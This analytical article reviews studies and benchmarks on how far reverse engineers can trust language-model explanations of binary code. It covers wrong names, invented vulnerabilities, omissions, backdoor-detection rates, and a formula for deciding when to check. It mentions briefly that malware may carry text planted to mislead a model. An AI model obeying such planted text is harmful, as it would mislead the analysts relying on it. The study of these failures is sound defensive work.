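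The write-ups also can't show how often the models were wrong, because they contain only the mistakes that participants failed to catch. One expert, for example, wrote that a model had reported a nonexistent use-after-free (a flaw in which a program uses memory it has already released). Basque and colleagues describe hallucinations as infrequent but give no count of errors in the 1,517 answers.

Participants who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower (correlation −0.35). The three invented overflows show one way the feature could lower a score. But participants who were already stuck may have turned to it as a last resort, which would produce the same correlation. With only 34 uses in total, a few people could strongly influence the result.

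Omissions are even harder to identify in this experiment. A missing checkpoint lowers the score, but the score doesn't show whether the model left the detail out or the participant overlooked it. One expert admitted to working too fast and relying too much on the model, adding that "sometimes it caused me to miss important details". This is one person's impression, but it illustrates how a plausible summary can give an analyst a reason to stop reading.

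### How the strongest and weakest participants used the model

Basque and colleagues also ranked participants by their understanding rate in the session with a model and compared the top ten with the bottom ten:

| | Top ten | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and novices | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 |
| Average understanding rate | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Queries in total | 29 | 37 |
| Queries per function | 1.71 | 3.43 |
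| Queries about functions of above-median length | 4.73 | 9.69 |

The difference in total queries wasn't significant, but the last two differences were. Repeated questions can mislead, for the reasons given in the previous section, but these figures don't show that they did so here, or that analysts should ask about each function only once or twice. Analysts who don't understand the first summary will keep asking, so poor understanding may have led to the extra queries. The bottom group also had nine novices and the top group only five, so some of the gap probably reflects skill. In addition, the understanding rate falls with every extra minute, including those spent on extra queries.

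The same problem affects the finding about timing. Nine of the top ten usually finished asking about a function on their first visit to it. Participants who worked this way had an average rate of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for all participants. (Their number is 11 in the text but 14 in a chart.) An early summary may well help, but people who grasp a function immediately also don't need to come back to it.

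The evidence on long functions is weaker still. In the heading for this finding, Basque and colleagues claim that models perform worse on functions of more than 40 lines. Their test measured how often the two groups asked about functions longer than the median of 31 lines, not the quality of the answers. The claim is plausible, since survey respondents made the same complaint, but establishing it would require scoring the answers.

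Experience with models made no measurable difference to participants' understanding. Those who had often or always used models for reverse engineering made about 20 queries in a session, compared with 35 for the others, perhaps because they were more cautious.

The experiment randomised only whether analysts had access to a model, so it can't separate the effects of how they used it from the effects of their skill and how well the session was going. Researchers would need to randomly assign some analysts a limit, such as one query per function, and compare them with analysts who had no limit to find out whether asking the model less helps.

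### Names from the analyst and names from the model

An analyst's database fills up with function names, variable names, types and comments as the work goes on. With a model, experts finished with an average of 84 such entries instead of 54, and novices with 67 instead of 41. (These averages imply increases of 56 and 63 percent, although the abstract gives "at least 66%".)

The entries that participants made themselves were associated with higher understanding scores, but the model's entries were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function is part of understanding it, because the analyst has to commit to a hypothesis about what it does. The analyst can skip that step when the model supplies the name.

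Understanding may instead lead to naming, because an analyst who has worked out what a function does can name it more easily. In the most common helpful sequence, which occurred 154 times, participants read a model's summary and then renamed the function themselves. Those who did this more often tended to have a higher understanding rate, which fits both explanations. Either way, analysts can test a summary by trying to name the function after reading it. If they can't, the summary probably doesn't contain enough information.

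The lack of a correlation doesn't mean that the model's names were wrong. Basque and colleagues compared the names with the functions' real purpose and accepted any name with the same meaning:

| | Correct names from the model | Correct names from people |
|---|---|---|
| 13 functions with known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 other functions | 57% | 65% |

The researchers call the difference for known algorithms statistically significant, but the p-value they report is 0.4. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and their threshold for significance is 0.05. They may have meant 0.04, but the official conference version also has 0.4, so the result is best treated as unconfirmed. The difference for the other functions wasn't significant.

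The model's names for custom functions matched what the functions do 57 percent of the time. This figure matters most to anyone using a renaming plugin.

### Trusting a misleading name

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment, shows directly how a misleading name can affect analysts. The study analysed answers from 40 people with reverse engineering experience, 30 of them students. They read four decompiled functions of up to 50 lines and answered two questions about each. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either plain Hex-Rays output or a version with names and types from DIRTY. This model is trained only to predict variable names and types, so it can't explain code in words or answer questions.

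Overall, the suggestions made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly or how long they took. But the average hides a striking result for one function, `postorder`, which walks through a tree of data and calls another function at every node. Participants had to say which of its three arguments was the tree, which was the function to call and which held extra information. Slightly simplified, DIRTY's version looked like this:

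```c
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
{
  /* ... */
  ret = e(cmp, t);
  /* ... */
}
```

DIRTY correctly predicted that one argument was a tree and another a function, but it put the function's label on the wrong argument. The name `cmp` and the type `cmpfn234` suggest a comparison function, but the code calls `e` and only passes `cmp` along. Nearly half of the people who saw DIRTY's version answered incorrectly, while almost everyone who saw the plain Hex-Rays version answered correctly, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

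Yang and colleagues asked participants how they had reached their answers. Those who were right had looked at how the code used each argument, and one wrote that the call was "at odds with the type information in the arguments". Those who were wrong had mostly taken the names and types at face value, and one called the names "very intuitive". Reading the one line that contains the call was enough to avoid the mistake. People's accounts of their own reasoning are imperfect evidence, and the researchers list one participant in both groups. But random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence of harm than the correlations in the larger one.

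The same pattern appeared across the other questions. Participants who answered incorrectly had rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly.

Suggested names helped in other places. In a function that joins two file paths, more people answered correctly when DIRTY had named an argument `str` and given it a text string type. But a bad name may slow down even readers who aren't fooled by it. In a third function, DIRTY used the name `ret` for a variable that the function never returns. People who saw this version and answered one of the questions correctly took about three and a half minutes longer than those who saw the plain version. Yang and colleagues suspect that the slower group had to search for the real return statements.

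### What people prefer and what helps them

Yang and colleagues found that participants clearly preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's placeholders, although the names didn't improve their results. But for a function that converts numbers to their negative form, participants with DIRTY's version answered faster on average and were more often correct, yet many reported that its types had hindered them.

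Many tool developers nevertheless evaluate their tools' output by asking people for their opinions. Zhou and colleagues had 15 people with relevant experience compare raw decompiled code with FidelityGPT's repaired version and rate its readability and correctness. *ALT4Decompile* (2025), which covers another decompilation system, describes a vote among 12 participants, who also chose the version that best preserved the original function's behaviour. Such judgements can show which code is more pleasant to read, but they are poor evidence of correctness because, as the tests described earlier showed, rewritten code can look clean and still behave differently from the binary.

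In the survey that followed Basque and colleagues' experiment, experts, too, rated several features as more useful than their own results suggested. Participants' opinions matched the results well only for summaries, which they considered helpful, and the search for vulnerabilities, which they considered harmful.

*REx86* (2025) describes a teaching experiment that gives another example of a gap between opinion and results. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, on assembly language and called the result REx86. They then gave students three hours to work out the purpose of a piece of malware written for the exercise. One group had comments and a chat assistant from REx86, another had the same help from the original model, and a third had neither. Among the 43 students in the analysis, about 53 percent of the REx86 group solved the task, compared with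 31 percent of those with the original model and 33 percent of those without help.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the group without help had only nine students. But students with REx86 agreed significantly more often that the model had helped them understand individual lines. The researchers asked for the students' opinion and didn't test them, so it is unknown whether they understood those lines better.

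The researchers' own examples also show how easily a reader can miss a false claim. In one, a series of instructions swaps groups of bits in a number. The original model vaguely described the code as likely encryption. REx86 correctly described it as a series of swaps, and added that an input of 1 gives 1,717,986,919. The researchers point out that REx86 got the order of two swaps wrong, but they don't mention that the number is wrong too. Following the printed instructions by hand moves the single bit from one end of the register to the other, which gives 2,147,483,648. The model made up its figure, but such an exact number looks like evidence that someone has run the code.

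### What stronger models might change

Nobody seems to have repeated the 48-person experiment with current models. Doria and colleagues come closest, since they gave the same two programs to newer models working alone. The scores below are averages out of the seven checkpoints. The researchers ranked the human participants by understanding rate, separately for each program:

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
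| Top 10 participants | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 participants | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 participants | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A write-up from one of the three strongest models covered more of the checkpoints than most participants found for themselves. Experts might therefore gain more from these models than they did from GPT-4o. The scores can't confirm this, because they don't measure how reading a write-up affects a person's work. A novice could receive a nearly complete explanation and still be unable to spot the one false claim in it.

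The weaker models sometimes produced full write-ups that were misleading because their claims had little or no evidence. Seventeen of the agents' runs scored zero, and in about 70 percent of these, the agent made no more than two meaningful tool requests before delivering its write-up. This happened only with open-weight models. An analyst can spot the problem without reading any assembly, because the log of tool requests shows whether the agent ever opened the functions it describes.

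### How analysts decide what to check

Interview and observation studies of how reverse engineers verify a model's answers are hard to find. Hu and colleagues list human involvement among the gaps in current research and recommend that studies report who judged the output, by what criteria and with how much effort.

Based on comments from the 48-person experiment, EURECOM reports that experts frequently needed to double-check or discard the model's output. One novice thought that models made the work faster on average, but that fixing their mistakes could in the worst case take as long as doing everything by hand. EURECOM compares the experts' result with an experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. It attributes much of that slowdown to time spent checking and correcting the output. The experts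 in the reverse engineering experiment didn't slow down in the same way, but checking may have used up some of the time they saved on known algorithms.

Research on everyday users suggests how people choose what to verify. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) questioned 192 people in the German-speaking world about their use of language models. Participants often checked answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, and usually accepted the rest. When they couldn't check an answer or thought the risk was low, they relied more on intuition.

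These participants weren't security analysts, and they were describing their own habits. If analysts behave similarly, they will check a reported vulnerability more carefully than a summary that makes a function sound routine. They will then catch false alarms but miss omissions, because they judge the function's importance from the same summary that left the detail out.

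## How far to rely on an explanation

An analyst can use an unchecked explanation as long as any mistake in it will come to light before it does much harm. A mistake that leads the analyst to open the wrong function first wastes a few minutes, but if it leads the analyst to tell a customer that an infected program is safe, nobody may ever notice the error.

### What an unchecked explanation can be used for

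| Use | Most damaging error | Check before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look next | Omission that makes an important function sound routine | No, but sample the functions it dismisses |
| Naming functions | Hallucinated algorithm or purpose | Not at once, if the name is marked as a guess |
| Writing a malware report | Hallucinated indicator or overstated behaviour | Yes, every claim that readers will act on |
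| Reporting a vulnerability | Exaggeration that turns a suspicious copy into an exploitable flaw | Yes, by triggering the flaw |
| Declaring a program harmless | Omission | Yes, starting from the code |

The safest use of an explanation is to decide where to look, because the analyst then reads the code anyway. Adopting the names it suggests is riskier, because a wrong name can affect later explanations. Calling a function `maybe_rc4` instead of `rc4_decrypt` avoids most of this risk without extra work. Readers of a malware report usually don't have the binary, but they block the addresses the report lists and search their networks for its registry keys, so one invented indicator copied from an explanation can waste many teams' time.

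A false report of a vulnerability also wastes other people's time. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, mention that the project behind the widely used download tool curl stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many were AI-generated nonsense. A reported vulnerability can be tested, though. In their benchmark, BinaryAudit, Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run any command placed after its `--max-cache-ttl` option, but the program reads that value as a number. Starting the server with a harmless command in that position would have shown that the report was wrong.

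In the same benchmark, a model wrongly dismissed dangerous code as harmless. The researchers added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that hands out network addresses, so that it would run any command it received in a certain field of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw the call that starts a command shell, but decided this was probably how the program normally runs scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from. The explanation sounded reasonable because the shell call was real and dnsmasq does run scripts. But it missed that a stranger on the network supplies the command, and a report without that fact would give an analyst no reason to test for it.

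Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's public ranking, lets analysts estimate how much a "harmless" verdict lowers the risk of a backdoor. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 49 percent of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17 percent of the clean programs. If an analyst gave it 1,000 programs, ten of them with a backdoor, it would find about five of the ten and wrongly flag about 168 of the other 990. Of the roughly 827 programs it cleared, about five would have a backdoor, so a "harmless" verdict would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. The remaining risk may be somewhat lower, because a model also fails the test if it detects a backdoor but gives the wrong location.

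### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if someone acts on the wrong claim, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the analyst always pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is therefore worthwhile when:

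*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The shares of unsupported claims that Karbab measured for AsmRAG can serve as *p*. Suppose a wrong claim costs an analyst 240 minutes, a check takes ten minutes, and the check always catches the error, so *d* = 1:

| Kind of claim | *p* | *p* × *d* × *L* | Decision | Loss above which a check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 7.3% | 17.5 minutes | Check | 137 minutes |
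| Structural | 2.0% | 4.8 minutes | Skip | 500 minutes |
| Mechanical | 0.5% | 1.2 minutes | Skip | 2,000 minutes |

The last column shows when to make an exception. A wrong constant in private notes will rarely waste 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, but one in a published detection rule easily could, because the loss includes the time of everyone who uses the rule. The results also depend on the assumed value of *d*. If the check caught only half of the false behavioural claims, it would save 8.8 minutes on average, less than the ten it takes.

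The rule's main weakness is that analysts rarely know *p* for their own model and code. Karbab's figures come from a small model that had a matching malware function to compare with, and other set-ups may do much worse. In the 48-analyst experiment, for example, 43 percent of the models' names for custom functions were wrong. At that rate, a ten-minute check saves time on average if a wrong name would waste more than 23 minutes.

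Measuring *p* takes a lot of work. If a wrong claim wastes 240 minutes and a check takes ten, the break-even value is 4.2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is lower, an analyst would have to check about 70 claims of the same kind and find no errors, which would take almost 12 hours. The result would apply only to similar code. Malware may contain text planted to mislead a model, so an error rate measured on ordinary software may understate the rate for malware.

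Omissions are harder to handle with this rule, because there is no claim to apply it to. An analyst can partly solve this by writing down what the explanation implies, such as "nothing in this program lets an outsider run commands". In the example of the 1,000 programs, the chance that this is wrong after a clean verdict was about 0.6 percent. If a missed backdoor leads to 200 hours of work and a search of the code would find half of those that the model missed, *p* × *d* × *L* is 0.006 × 0.5 × 12,000 minutes, so the search is worth at most 36 minutes. If the loss were 2,000 hours, the limit would be six hours. These inputs are guesses, but even with rough figures, a "harmless" verdict can justify a much longer check than a single claim about a loop.

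### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

An analyst who doesn't know *p* may estimate it from how convincing the explanation sounds. Two experiments suggest this is unreliable, although neither involved binary code.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't verify the answer. The participants, all high school graduates, judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats: the answer alone, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument written afterwards to support the answer, or arguments both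 for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

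Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided format really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Overall accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and it was as high with full reasoning traces as with the two-sided format. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47 percent) among people who saw no explanation. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of six or seven points could easily be chance.

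The clearest warning is that participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful, yet also accepted wrong answers most often with it. They accepted the smallest share of wrong answers with the two-sided format. An analyst could easily try that format on binaries by asking for the best case that a function is safe and the best case that it isn't, with the instructions that support each.

Participants' sense of being helped was also a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent accepted and 67 percent judged correctly when they rated it unhelpful.

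Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues examined the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They showed 301 people answers to exam and trivia questions by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, the explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

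People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the ordinary explanations didn't convey.

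Steyvers and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the wording matched those probabilities, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers. People's ratings became more accurate, but their own answers didn't improve, presumably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

The models are old, and the participants had no way to check the explanations, whereas an analyst has the binary. Still, an analyst who reads only the explanation is in the same position as the participants in both experiments. A long explanation that describes every loop in a function may feel more reliable than a single sentence, but it also makes more claims that could be wrong.

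### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Confirming a model's verdict doesn't confirm its explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in C and C++ source code, not binaries.

One of their examples is a function that removes an entry from a cache and then uses memory it has already released. A model correctly reported this type of flaw but put it in the wrong place. It relied on an outdated comment suggesting that the helper function `cache_remove` releases the entry, but `cache_remove` only takes the entry out of an index. The flaw is a few lines later, where the function releases the entry's name and then writes that name to a log. A developer who fixed the line identified in the explanation would leave the flaw in place. A stripped binary has no comments, but a wrong function name can mislead a model in the same way.

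Two security experts first read ordinary written explanations by four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Depending on the model, 19 to 34 percent of the responses contained claims that nobody could verify from the code provided, such as assumptions about what another function does. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability, in 44 percent of its responses, and 61 percent of those claims were wrong. (The abstract states that about 60 percent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results don't contain that figure.)

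The researchers then built VERA, a system that makes reasoning easier to audit. The model has to fill in a record with four parts: the variables and memory operations involved, the changes of state along each path (such as from allocated to freed), a finding for each type of flaw, and the verdict. VERA compares the record with the source code and looks for contradictions within it. Most of its eight checks use fixed rules instead of a language model. Applied to records from six models, the rule-based checks failed about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong:

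| What the check looks for | Failed, verdict right | Failed, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| References to paths that the record doesn't define | 23% | 22% |
| Operations missing from the trace | 31% | 31% |
| State changes that don't match the code | 39% | 39% |
| A verdict that contradicts the reasoning | 64% | 59% |

The nearly equal columns are weaker evidence than they seem that a right verdict is no sign of sound reasoning, because they have two other possible explanations. Some failures may be slips in filling in the form, such as forgetting to list a variable that didn't matter, and these would occur equally often whether the verdict was right or wrong. Many right verdicts may also have been luck, since the four models were right 46 to 60 percent of the time in the experts' earlier review, and guessing would give 50 percent.

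In VERA's results, all six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, and VERA found at least one reasoning error in 98 percent of these cases. An analyst who asked all six would have seen them agree on the wrong answer. A language model that reviewed ordinary written explanations as a whole found nothing wrong in 87 percent of the cases where VERA reported an error, although this comparison assumes VERA's findings are correct.

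VERA can't yet check for every kind of mistake reliably. The two checks that rely mainly on a language model were unreliable, so Hu, Ahir and colleagues left them out of these comparisons. One looks for unsupported assumptions, such as the model's assumption in the dnsmasq example that the command came from an innocent source. The other looks for different pointers to the same memory.

A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but it doesn't confirm that a vulnerability report explains the flaw correctly, and developers rely on the explanation to know which line to change. Veritas therefore also checks that the crash's location and cause match the claim.

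### The case for relying on explanations

People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with an analyst working alone. In the 48-analyst experiment, misunderstandings were as common without a model as with one, and people named custom functions only slightly more accurately than the models did. Overruling a model on instinct is no safer than accepting its answer. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39 percent of the time. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, but an analyst working on an unfamiliar program may not be much better placed.

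Checking everything can also cost more than the errors would. Karbab's explanations contained about 4.3 claims each. Using the same assumptions as before, the comparison for an average explanation is:

| | Time spent checking | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | 43 minutes | 24 minutes | 19 minutes lost |
| Check only behavioural claims | 9 minutes | 16 minutes | 7 minutes gained |
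| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking every claim would be worse than checking none, but checking only the behavioural claims is worthwhile because they include most of the unsupported ones. Tools can shorten each check by linking the explanation to the code it describes. Karbab found that 97 percent of AsmRAG's explanations pointed to a specific region of the binary, which saves the analyst from searching for it. If this cut a check from ten minutes to two, structural claims would be worth checking too.

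There is reasonable evidence that newer models do better. In Quesma's ranking, the best detection rate rose from 21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 49 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The ranking's newest models are from early 2026, so it probably understates what current models can do. Grabowski and colleagues describe their backdoors as fairly easy for a skilled person to spot, which makes the scores less impressive but suggests room for quick improvement. But newer versions aren't always better. GPT-5.4 scored 18 percent at its highest reasoning setting, while a version of the older GPT-5.2 tuned for programming scored 46 percent at the same setting. An analyst therefore can't assume that this year's model will make no more errors than last year's.

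Systems that test their own claims have the strongest results. Veritas, for example, produced very few false positives. An analyst can reasonably rely on a flaw reported by such a system with little further checking, because the evidence is a run of the program and doesn't depend on the model's wording. A report of no flaws is less reliable, because Veritas looks for only one family of them.

The tuned version of GPT-5.2 shows the same imbalance. It raised no false alarms on the clean programs, so any backdoor it reports deserves immediate attention, although the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to show that its false alarm rate is close to zero. But it failed to locate 54 percent of the backdoors. Even if it never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 1 percent risk of a backdoor only to about 0.5 percent, and the analyst would still have to search the code before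 calling the program harmless.
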